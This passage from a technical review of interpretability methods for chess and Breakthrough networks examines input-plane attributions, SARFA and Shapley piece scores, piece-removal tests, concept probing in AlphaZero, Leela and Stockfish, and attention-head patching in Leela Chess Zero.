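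The same warning applies to every plane, because positive and negative scores cancel in the average. Suppose the value were a weighted sum of the inputs. An input with weight *w* would score w · (x − x′) in each position, where x′ is its average. These scores would average to zero over the same positions, however large *w* is. A plane's average score can therefore differ from zero only because the network is nonlinear, so a small score is little evidence that the plane is unimportant. Averaging absolute values, as Clark did for Penumbra, would have avoided the cancellation.

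The average position is also not a chess position, since its planes contain fractions of pawns. Clark avoided integrated gradients for Penumbra because of these fractions. One alternative is to use many real positions as baselines and average the results. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that a form of completeness still holds, with the average output over the baselines replacing F(x′). But the path between two real positions still passes through fractional boards, and the cancellation would get worse. Reversing the path between two positions reverses the sign of every score, so if the positions and baselines came from the same collection, every plane's average score would be zero.

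The checkerboard plane scores zero because it is the same in every position. It always equals its own average, which is the baseline, so the factor x − x′ is zero. Integrated gradients with this baseline therefore can't detect any use the network makes of the plane. Clark's plain gradients gave Penumbra's planes for light and dark squares scores well above zero, but this difference comes from the scoring methods and doesn't show whether either network needs the plane.

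Larger scores do not indicate a stronger network. In Czech and colleagues' charts, the scale runs to 0.010 in either direction for the original network and 0.002 for the extended one, although the extended network is stronger.

### Whether the scores confirm the gain

The researchers measured a gain of 96.7 Elo from adding 15 planes and removing two. They did not measure the Elo change for each feature separately, so we cannot check whether the scores rank the features in the same order as their effects on playing strength. The two planes with all of a player's pieces may have contributed most of the gain or none of it. Some of the gain may have come from removing the colour and move-number planes.

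The scores show that the value output responds to the new planes, but not whether this helps or hurts. Czech and colleagues removed the colour plane because they thought its influence might be harmful, so by their reasoning a high score would have favoured dropping it. They also write that their analysis suggests colour has limited importance, but the chart they cite is for the extended network, which has no colour plane.

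As with Penumbra, testing the Elo effect of each change separately would require very many games. If the nine changes in the table of planes contributed equally, each would be worth about 11 Elo, well below the error margin of 30 for the whole set. It would be more realistic to start by testing the ten material planes as one group and the two planes of all pieces as another.

The study comes closest to linking particular features with a particular skill in its test of endgames where each side has one bishop and the two bishops are on opposite colours. These endgames are often drawn even when one side has extra pawns. Czech and colleagues write that the two planes of all pieces, together with the new value outputs, significantly improve the network's evaluation of such endgames. They tested 20 positions, 15 draws and five wins. The value should be close to 0 for a draw and close to 1 or −1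 for a win.

| Positions | Original network, average size of value | Extended network, average size of value | Positions where the extended network was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 draws | 0.447 | 0.399 | 8 |
| 5 wins | 0.519 | 0.519 | 3 |

The extended network was better on barely more than half of the draws, and the 95% interval for its average improvement on them is about −0.03 to +0.12. The researchers illustrate the drawn position with the largest improvement, which comes from a 1971 game between Miller and Saidy. The two networks also differ in all of the new inputs and in the value outputs, so even a clear improvement could not be attributed to the two planes of all pieces. The plane that marks opposite-coloured bishops would be at least as likely a cause.

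## Scoring pieces on the board in chess and Breakthrough

A single piece is easier to test than an input plane, because a researcher can take it off the board and run the same program on the new position without retraining. Many methods for scoring pieces do this and record how the program's output changes, so their scores already measure the effect of removal on that output. Researchers still need to test whether the scores predict anything else, such as the result of the game.

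### SARFA and the pieces behind a move

SARFA, which Huber and colleagues tried on Atari agents, scores pieces by their importance for a particular move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Explain Your Move* to correct two faults in earlier scores. In one example, White moves a bishop to b6, where a knight on a4 protects it, and traps Black's queen and rook. Removing White's queen from d1 makes every move worse, so a score based on the value marks the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing Black's pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move stronger, so a score based on the whole policy marks that pawn as important.

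SARFA needs a Q-value, Q(a), for every legal move *a*, which is the program's estimate of how well it will do after that move. Let *m* be the chosen move. After taking a piece away, SARFA recomputes the Q-values, ignores any move that is legal in only one of the two positions, and turns the rest into shares that add up to 1:

P(m) = exp(Q(m)) / Σ exp(Q(a)), summed over all the moves.

The fall in the chosen move's share is Δp = P(m) before removal − P(m) after removal. It is zero if removing a piece lowers every move's value by the same amount, as with the queen on d1.

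To discount pieces like the pawn on c6, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and computes the shares of the other moves among themselves, R(a) before removal and R′(a) after. It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the two sets of shares are the same and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ R′(a) · ln(R′(a) / R(a)), and K = 1 / (1 + D).

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

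S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and the two other moves have 1 each, which gives the chosen move a share of 0.58. The table shows three invented removals that resemble removing the queen, the knight and the pawn in the position above.

| Piece removed | Q-values after removal | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (all moves get worse) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
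| Knight (only the chosen move gets worse) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Pawn (another move gets better) | 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The ranking is as intended, but the discount for the pawn is small. The pawn would have scored 0.50 with K = 1. The discount is much larger when the removal makes a very unlikely move likely. If a move rises from 1% to 99% of the remaining share, K falls to 0.18, and the same Δp gives a score of 0.23.

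The scores also depend on the unit of the Q-values. If the unit is a pawn, a move that is one pawn better than another gets a share 2.7 times as large. If the unit is a hundredth of a pawn, the share is e¹⁰⁰ times as large, and the best move gets almost all of the total.

The formula gives no score to the piece that makes the move, because removing that piece makes the move impossible. The published maps highlight such pieces anyway, so the program that drew them presumably treats them separately. For a piece that discourages a move, the formula can give a score outside SARFA's intended range of 0 to 1. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn on g2, the probability of Leela's mating move rose by 63 percentage points. Δp = −0.63 and K = 1 would give that pawn a score of −3.4.

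### Comparison with chess experts

Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with human judgement on 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

The measure of agreement was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the fraction of marked pieces that score above a threshold against the fraction of unmarked pieces that do, for every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. For example, if two marked pieces score 0.9 and 0.4 and three unmarked pieces score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

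SARFA had an AUC of 0.92 and agreed with the experts better than both the scores of Greydanus and colleagues and a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues that uses the fall in the chosen move's Q-value. The harmonic mean also beat several other ways of combining Δp and *K*, though the comparison used the same 100 puzzles.

The researchers then randomly chose one piece in each puzzle that the experts had not marked, removed it, and scored the remaining pieces again. The AUC was still 0.92, so the scores agreed with the experts just as well as before. It was also 0.92 when they instead chose from the pieces SARFA had rated unimportant. They did not remove marked pieces to see whether the program's play suffered more, so these results don't show that the program depends on the important pieces.

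Agreement with experts is also poor evidence of what a program uses. An expert would have little reason to mark the white pawn on g2 as important for the mate on h7, although the pawn strongly influenced Leela's policy. A score that correctly identified this influence would do worse in a comparison with experts. A score could also agree with experts without using the program at all, for example by marking the pieces closest to the move's target square. Testing such a score would show how much of the 0.92 depends on the program.

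These chess tests used Stockfish 10, which combined a heuristic evaluation with a search and had no neural network. A chess network appears only in an appendix, which shows example maps for a version of Leela.

In a separate study, forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved puzzles with or without a saliency map. They solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' maps and 25% with Iyer and colleagues' maps. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures. The improvement with SARFA shows that its maps are useful hints, but a map of the pieces behind the correct move gives away part of the solution, so it would help a player whether or not it described how the program found the move.

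### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

SARFA explains a choice of move, whereas *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides the evaluation of a position among its pieces, using Shapley values from cooperative game theory. If the board starts with only the two kings and the other pieces are added one at a time, a piece's Shapley value is the average change in the evaluation when it is added, taken over every possible order.

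Engines usually give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato converts a score *s* into a winning probability for White, p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368 · s)), so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59%. The kings always stay on the board, and a position with only kings counts as 50%. The Shapley values therefore add up to the full position's winning probability minus 50%.

In Spinnato's worked example, White has rooks on e4 and e3, Black has a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. Each of the three pieces can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations.

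| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7% |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3% |
| All three | 50% |

The three pieces can arrive in six orders. The rook on e4 comes first in two of them and adds 48.3 points each time. In one order it follows only the other rook and adds 1.7 points, and in another it follows only the queen and adds 26.0. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 21.7. The average is

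(48.3 + 48.3 + 1.7 + 26.0 + 21.7 + 21.7) / 6 = 28 points.

The other rook also gets 28 points and the queen gets −56, so the values add up to zero, as they should for an even position. Removing the pieces changes White's probability by smaller amounts: it falls by 21.7 points without the rook on e4, falls by 22.3 without the rook on e3, and rises by 49.7 without the queen. Spinnato warns that a Shapley value reflects many hypothetical boards and does not give the change that would follow from removing the piece.

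A piece can have a negative value for its own side. In one position where Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 is worth −16 points, because in several of the reduced positions White can give checkmate only if the pawn is absent.

The only evidence that these values are useful is a set of examples. Spinnato shows that they fit familiar chess ideas, such as an active rook being worth more than a trapped one, but reports no controlled study with players and no systematic test against removal. Computing time also limits the method, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra piece. A position with 14 pieces besides the kings already takes about five minutes. To compare Stockfish and Leela on a position with 16 such pieces, or 65,536 combinations, Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 of them. A white rook is worth 41 points with Stockfish and 35 with Leela, but without error margins,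 it's unclear how much of this gap comes from sampling.

### Removing pieces in Breakthrough

The most direct test of whether scores for pieces predict the effect of removing them uses Breakthrough, a simpler game than chess. All the pieces are alike, and there is no king. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to reach the far row or capture every opposing piece wins, and there are no draws.

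*Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2022) uses Breakthrough on a board with five columns and six rows, where each side starts with ten pieces. Its AlphaZero-style network was trained on 630,000 games of self-play. The network's input has one plane for the pieces of the player to move, one for the opponent's pieces and one for the colour of the player to move. Unlike AlphaZero's input, it includes no earlier positions, so removing a piece from the current position removes it from the input entirely. The scores are for the network's value output, which ranges from −1 to 1.

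They stopped 10,000 games after 10 to 30 single moves. For each scoring method, they played one game from the unchanged position and another after removing the piece that the method ranked highest for the player to move. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) also gives the results for the lowest-ranked piece, with the positions sorted into nine groups by the network's evaluation. The table shows the unweighted average over the nine groups. When no piece was removed, the player to move won 49.9% of the games.

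| Method | How it scores a piece | Wins without the highest-ranked piece | Wins without the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in value when only that piece is missing | 31.7% | 47.0% |
| LIME | Its weight in a linear model fitted to the values of boards with random pieces missing | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Shapley value sampling | Average change in value as pieces arrive in random orders | 32.7% | 54.4% |
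| DeepLIFT | Its share of the difference from an empty board, assigned layer by layer with fixed rules | 33.2% | 46.9% |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the path from an empty board | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| GradientShap | A similar average at randomly chosen points, with noise | 34.0% | 52.9% |
| Gradient times input | Slope at the actual position | 44.0% | 51.3% |

For six of the seven methods, removing the highest-ranked piece lowered the player's win rate by 16 to 18 points. In the positions the network rated highest, where the player normally won 90% of games, the rate fell to between 50% and 57%. The plain gradient was much worse at finding an important piece, and removing the one it ranked highest lowered the win rate by only 6 points. If the groups were of similar size, each average would have a margin of error of about one point, so occlusion's small lead over LIME and Shapley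 value sampling may be due to chance.

The plain gradient's errors in ranking pieces must come from earlier in the network than the final tanh, where the effect of one piece can depend on which others are present. The network computes the value as v = tanh(u), where *u* is an unbounded number, so the gradient for each piece is (1 − v²) times the gradient of *u*. The first factor is small when the tanh saturates, with *v* close to 1 or −1, but it is the same for every piece in the position and can't change their order.

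The methods compare differently on the lowest-ranked pieces. Removing the lowest-ranked piece lowered the player's win rate by about 3 or 4 points for occlusion, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, but raised it for the other four methods, including the plain gradient. Pálsson suggests that losing an unimportant piece may help a player avoid zugzwang, where every move does harm. This explanation is not obvious, because a spare piece usually provides harmless moves. A simpler possibility is that some pieces block others on their own side.

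Pálsson and Björnsson did not report the effect of removing a random piece, so we can't tell how much of the 16 to 18 point loss would occur whichever piece was removed. Still, the gap of about 22 points between the highest- and lowest-ranked pieces for Shapley value sampling is good evidence that its ranking is informative.

Much of that information may be simple. The researchers trained a second model to predict each piece's score from a few properties, such as its row, whether it was the furthest forward and whether another piece supported it. Row was the most influential property for each of the three methods they show, and for Shapley value sampling it had about five times the influence of the next property. Ranking the pieces by row, without using the network, would therefore be a demanding and useful comparison.

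### One piece or many

Occlusion did well when the researchers removed one piece, but not when they removed several. In another test, they started from positions where the player to move had a slight advantage and removed that player's pieces one at a time, lowest-ranked first. A good ranking should keep the win rate high for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley value sampling did best, while occlusion and the plain gradient did notably worse than the rest.

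Redundancy could explain the difference. If two pieces guard the same square and either is enough, occlusion gives both a score of zero, and the test is likely to remove both early, leaving the square undefended. Shapley values give each guard half the credit, and LIME samples boards where both are missing, so these two methods should be better at predicting the effect of a series of removals.

One position in the study may show the same effect. White is to move and can win with just the pieces on d4 and c3. Occlusion gives little importance to a black defender on b4, perhaps because White is already winning and removing the defender barely changes the value. LIME and Shapley value sampling rate the defender much higher, because without it White would have more ways to win.

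Four single moves before the win, the researchers also recorded the score of the piece that would reach the far row. LIME and Shapley value sampling gave this piece the highest scores, and occlusion gave it the lowest. The researchers treat a high score as correct, but they did not test this by removing anything. If a second piece could have won just as easily, the program did not depend on the one that reached the far row, and occlusion's low score would be right.

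### A missing piece changes the game

Removing a piece from the board changes both the network's input and the game, whereas the game stayed the same when Clark left an input plane out of Penumbra's network. A player who loses a strong attacking piece will win less often however they choose their moves, so a fall in the win rate is not by itself evidence about the network.

The two effects can be separated on paper. Let *x* be the original position and *x*′ the position without the piece. Let *W* be the average result of the games from a position, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let *e* = W − v be the error in the network's value. Then

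W(x) − W(x′) = [v(x) − v(x′)] + [e(x) − e(x′)].

Occlusion measures the first bracket exactly, so it needs no further test as a description of the value output. Predicting game results also depends on the second bracket, which concerns how accurately the network evaluates positions. If those evaluations are badly wrong, even an exact occlusion score would fail to predict results.

The network's errors are not negligible, even when no piece is missing. It overestimated the advantage in two groups of positions. In one, its average value was 0.67, but the player to move won only 74% of the games, an average result of 0.48. In the other, the value was 0.45 and the average result was 0.28.

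A cleaner test of dependence would hide the piece from the network but leave it on the board. The network would evaluate every position in its search without seeing the piece, which could still move and capture. Any fall in the win rate would then come from the missing information. This test is closer to Clark's experiment, although the input would also be unfamiliar to a network that had never trained with hidden pieces.

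### Illegal and unfamiliar positions

Puri and colleagues never remove a king, and they leave any other piece in place if removing it would make the position illegal. This rule excludes some of the most important pieces in chess tactics. For example, if a white bishop pins the black queen to the black king, SARFA can't score the queen on White's turn, because removing it would leave Black in check with White to move, which is illegal.

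Spinnato handles such cases by giving the move to the other side, and assigns a probability of 50% if the position is still illegal. One of his examples has this kind of pin. Black has a king on a8, a queen on b7 and a rook on a7, and White, who is to move, has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four pieces other than the kings, four include the bishop but not the black queen, and all four are illegal. Giving Black the move makes three of them legal. The fourth, which has only the bishop and the black rook besides the kings, is still illegal because both kings are in check, so the method assigns it 50%.

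The −23 points that Spinnato reports for the pinned queen therefore depend partly on these substitutions. Changing the side to move is itself a large intervention, because one extra move can decide a tactical position. The score combines the effect of removing the queen with the effect of changing whose turn it is.

Breakthrough has no checks, so removing a piece almost never makes the position illegal, but the result can still be unlike any position the network saw in training. The later stages of the successive-removal test take away up to 90% of one player's pieces and none of the opponent's. Most of the gradient-based methods also use an all-zero input as their baseline, which represents an empty board with Black to move and cannot occur in a game. When White is to move, the path from this baseline to the actual position changes the colour plane along with the pieces.

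LIME and Shapley value sampling rely heavily on boards with many missing pieces, yet they gave the best results overall. The network's values for these boards must therefore contain some useful information in Breakthrough, where a board with few pieces follows the same simple logic as a full one. In chess, removing several pieces can turn a middlegame into an endgame with different priorities, so these methods may not work as well.

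## Concepts in Stockfish's network: how well they are decoded and how much they matter

A mate threat or an unsafe king depends on several pieces, so a researcher can't test its importance by taking one piece off the board. Researchers usually look for such concepts with concept probing, in which they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, they conclude that the network represents the concept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) used Stockfish, whose newer versions have a neural network, to test whether a probe's accuracy also indicates how much a concept matters to playing strength.

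### Reading a concept from activations

A concept in this sense is a function that gives each position a number, such as 1 if the player to move can give checkmate and 0 otherwise. The researcher runs many positions through the network and records the activations *h* at one layer, together with the concept's value. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

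Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and *b*, not the chess network. If half of the test positions contain the concept, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some studies therefore report 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A researcher could rank concepts by how accurately a probe decodes them. A network has limited capacity and training favours whatever improves its predictions, so a clearly represented concept is presumably useful. Probing also requires no games and no retraining, so it is practical for hundreds of concepts.

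A probe's accuracy depends only on the layers up to the one being probed, whereas a saliency score also depends on the network's output. Scrambling all the later weights would ruin the network's play without changing the probe's accuracy. Suppose a layer has two activations, one recording the material balance and the other a mate threat, and the output uses only the first. A probe would detect the mate threat with 100% accuracy, but the gradient of the output with respect to the second activation would be zero, and ablating that activation would not change the output.

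TCAV, a method Pálsson describes, turns a probe into a saliency score. It treats the probe's weights w as a direction in the activations and measures how fast the output y changes along it, w · ∇y. The Stockfish experiments compared importance only with probing accuracy, so they don't show whether this score would have predicted importance better.

### What probing found in AlphaZero and Leela

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero for the components of an older, handcrafted Stockfish evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They trained linear probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its training. Each probe took 16,384 activations as input, so they added a penalty that shrinks the weights, many of them to zero. As controls, they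 trained probes on the input planes and probes to predict random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. Each concept is a function of the position, which the input already describes, so the network's layers had only put existing information into a form that a simple probe could decode.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probing measures correlation, not causation. Two of their other results come closer to showing whether the network uses a concept. Many concepts became decodable at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. They also predicted the network's value output from sets of concepts, and found that material dominated early in training while king safety and mobility became important later. But neither result comes from removing a concept, and a concept can predict the value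 because it tends to occur with something else that the network uses.

AlphaZero's network is not public, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on Leela networks with almost the same architecture. They tested eight concepts, plus a control with random labels, at 12 stages of training. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. The network learned to represent being in check first, then threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns were clearer in earlier layers. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on one network, but the study again measured only accuracy.

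In another experiment, Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to reproduce the policy of an existing one, together with a module that hides as many entries in the new network's input piece planes as it can. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the module gave low importance to the king about to be mated. They suggest that the king's location was predictable without being shown, because it stood on a common square beside its rook. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose.

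This tests which pieces a retrained network needs as input, but reveals little about which concepts the original network uses. Even for pieces, hiding an entry may not remove the information. The module receives the whole position as input, so its choice of what to hide can pass information about the position to the network, much as the shape of a mask can reveal the label of an image. Hammersborg and Strümke themselves suspect that some of the information is obscured rather than removed.

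### Hiding a concept from Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson needed a measure of importance that did not depend on probes. Stockfish made this practical because its network is small, its training data are public, and Pálsson could train a version from scratch in about 12 hours on one graphics card. The network outputs only a value, which guides a search. Pálsson and Björnsson used version 15.1 and probed the activations after the second layer, because the input is still easy to read after the first layer, and deeper in the network the computation splits into separate paths for different numbers of pieces.

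They could not leave a concept out of the input as Clark left out a plane. They also cite evidence that erasing the information a probe relies on can leave part of the concept behind and destroy other useful information. Instead, they hid examples of the concept during training. The training program skipped each position with the concept and drew another to replace it, so the restricted network trained on as many positions as the regular one, but none with the concept. In the worst case, this excluded just under 14% of the data.

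Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular version, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Concept | Positions hidden during training | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
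| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be irrelevant. Its loss is within the margin of error, which suggests that skipping positions does little harm in itself. The larger losses mostly match what chess players are taught, for example that a pair of bishops is worth more than a pair of knights.

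Pálsson and Björnsson approximated each network's evaluation by a weighted sum of the differences in pieces between the two sides, to see what the restricted networks had failed to learn. The network trained without bishop pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, the one trained without knight pair advantages overvalued the second knight, and the one trained without queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less than the others did.

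Half a pawn is a small error for a queen, which players usually count as nine pawns. The restricted network must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, perhaps those where both sides have queens and one is about to be lost. The loss of 31.6 Elo is therefore the effect of never training on positions where only one side has a queen. A program that could not tell whether it was a queen ahead would surely lose far more Elo.

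### How strong the correlation is

Pálsson and Björnsson probed for each concept with a linear model, a set of decision trees and a small neural network, using a million positions from Lichess games. They compared the Elo losses with the probe's accuracy on the regular network, the fall in accuracy when the concept was hidden during training, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network. The table shows the correlations.

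| Probe | Accuracy | Fall when concept was hidden | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

They conclude that accuracy and importance are only moderately correlated, and recommend using neural network probes and the fall in accuracy where possible.

"Moderately" is a fair description of these six concepts, but six is too few to support a conclusion about chess concepts in general. The method used earlier for Penumbra's correlation gives a 95% interval of −0.28 to 0.96 for the linear probe's 0.69. With six points, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero. None in the accuracy column reaches that, but the 0.92 for the fall in accuracy does, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.99. The intervals overlap too much to establish that the fall in accuracy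 is the better measure, and the differences between the three probes are even smaller.

The correlation also depends on which concepts were chosen. Queen advantage had the highest accuracy and the largest Elo loss, while the dark-square pawns had the lowest accuracy and the smallest loss. Accuracy and Elo loss therefore give the same order for all 9 pairs that include either concept, out of 15 possible pairs. Since the researchers designed the pawn concept to be irrelevant, some of the correlation comes from telling it apart from real chess concepts, which is easy.

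A more informative comparison is between the bishop pair and knight pair advantages, two similar concepts with nearly identical probing accuracies. Hiding the bishop pair advantage lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo, while hiding the knight pair advantage lowered it by 10.0. The difference is well outside the margins of error from the games, but those margins don't include variation between training runs. The study does not report repeated runs for each concept, and this variation was large in Penumbra's retraining test.

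Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict the Elo losses. They fitted a straight line to five concepts, predicted the loss for the sixth, and repeated this for each concept in turn. When they used accuracy alone, the average error was between 8.8 and 9.8 Elo, depending on the probe. Guessing the average loss of the other five concepts would give an error of 10.2 Elo, so accuracy improved the predictions only slightly, despite correlations of around 0.7.

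The fall in accuracy predicted the Elo loss much better, with an error of 3.7 Elo for the neural network probe. But measuring it requires training a new network for each concept, and a researcher who has trained that network can measure the Elo loss directly by playing games. The fall in accuracy and the Elo loss also come from the same restricted network. If that network happened to train badly, both could be larger than they should be, which would inflate the correlation.

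Testing more concepts would help to estimate the correlation more precisely. With 50 concepts, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82. Training 50 restricted networks would take 25 days on one graphics card, not counting the time to play games with them.

### Represented but not used

The restricted networks are direct evidence that a network can represent a concept without having trained on it. When Pálsson and Björnsson left every example of a less important concept out of training, probing accuracy for that concept stayed about the same. For instance, the probe could still identify positions with opposite-coloured bishops, although the network had not evaluated any during training.

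One reason is that a network passes on much of its input, whether or not later layers need it. Pálsson notes that probes often do very well even on untrained networks, especially convolutional ones, which preserve the layout of the input. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on an untrained network should correct for this, but in the Stockfish test it did not improve the correlation between probe accuracy and importance.

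A probe can also rely on information that is only correlated with the concept. If a network encodes how many pieces are left, a probe could use this to guess whether the queens are off the board, because queens have often been exchanged by the time few pieces remain. The probe would do better than chance even if the network had no separate representation of the queens.

High probing accuracy doesn't necessarily distinguish a strong network from a weak one. Pálsson describes a comparison of two Go programs, one rated about 1900 and the other above 5000. Their probing accuracies were highly correlated across concepts, and the stronger program's were only slightly higher.

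### Used but hard to decode

A probe can also miss a concept that the network uses. Let *w* be 1 if White has a queen and 0 if not, and let *b* be the same for Black. A network might evaluate the position using w − b, which shows who is ahead, but the concept in the Stockfish test is true whenever only one side has a queen, whichever side that is.

| White has a queen (*w*) | Black has a queen (*b*) | w − b | Only one side has a queen |
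|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

No weighted sum of *w* and *b* can separate the two "yes" rows from the two "no" rows. If the four cases were equally common, a linear probe given only these two numbers could reach at most 75% accuracy, even though the network had the information it needed. A probe with one hidden layer could separate the rows by adding max(w − b, 0) and max(b − w, 0).

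Compression causes a similar difficulty. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to compress the 768 entries describing a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They probed for whether White had a queen. As training continued, the linear probe became less accurate on the 32 numbers, even though accuracy on the reconstructed position kept rising or had already reached 100%. The reconstruction is computed only from the 32 numbers, so they still contained the information, but in a form that the linear probe could not fully decode. The neural network probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers did follow the trend seen on the reconstructed position.

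The same may have happened in AlphaZero, where Pálsson notes that the accuracy of the linear probes sometimes fell during training or in later layers. However, every one of these concepts can be computed from the position, so a large enough probe might compute the concept itself from activations that merely preserve the input. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which are less able to do this. Changing the type of probe can reveal more of what a layer contains, but it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that information.

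A program can act on a concept before its network represents it clearly, because search can discover a move's consequences. Pálsson describes a study of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex. With search, the program improved at choosing moves that required certain concepts before probes improved at finding those concepts in its network.

Finally, a probe tests for one definition of a concept, and the network may use another. Pálsson also probed Stockfish's network for the components of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, and found that king safety and threats were the hardest to decode. When he approximated the evaluation by a weighted sum of those components, king safety had a Shapley value of 0.019 for the network, compared with 0.086 for the handcrafted function. The lower value could mean that king safety has little effect on the network's evaluation, or that the network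 evaluates the danger to a king by different and better rules, which a probe for the old formula would largely miss. The second explanation fits two positions that he examined, in which the handcrafted function rated the attacking side higher because of king safety, while the network correctly rated the defender higher.

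## Attention heads in Leela Chess Zero

A probe only reads information from a network, but researchers can alter or remove an attention head's contribution and see whether the network chooses a different move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of each head in Leela with its output on a slightly different board, which gives each head a perturbation score. They then cut connections within some heads, which tests whether a head with a high score also has a large removal effect.

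### How a head moves information

Leela's network holds a list of 768 numbers for each square and updates it in every layer. Much of a layer works on one square at a time, so information about h4 reaches g6 through attention. For each receiving square *q* and sending square *k*, a head computes a score s(q, k). It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each receiving square, and uses them to average what the squares send:

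A(q, k) = exp(s(q, k)) / Σ exp(s(q, j)), summed over all squares *j*

o(q) = Σ A(q, k) · v(k), summed over all squares *k*.

Here v(k) is the information the head takes from square *k*, and o(q) is what the head adds to square *q*. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so all 360 heads have about 1.5 million.

After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target). Information from any other square must reach one of these two to affect the move's score.

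### Choosing puzzles and altered boards

In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate that follows, information about h4 should influence g6.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and selected positions where the network was likely to need look-ahead. It kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller Leela network gave none of them more than 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

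For each puzzle, they made an altered board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The alteration had to push Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. Activation patching copies part of Leela's activations on the altered board into its run on the original board. Copying all of them would lower the log-odds of the correct move by at least 2.2, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 10%. Copying the activations for one square or head at a time shows where in the network the change matters.

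In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, and in late layers, patching the target square of the first move did. Both results are expected, because the altered square is the only difference in the input and the network reads the first move's score partly from that move's target square. The middle layers are more informative. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, compared with an average of only 0.55 for the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle.

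### One weight in head L12H12

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target (from h4 to g6 in the example).

Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Patching therefore identified a head that the network uses, although in most puzzles removing the single weight lowered the log-odds by less than 1.5.

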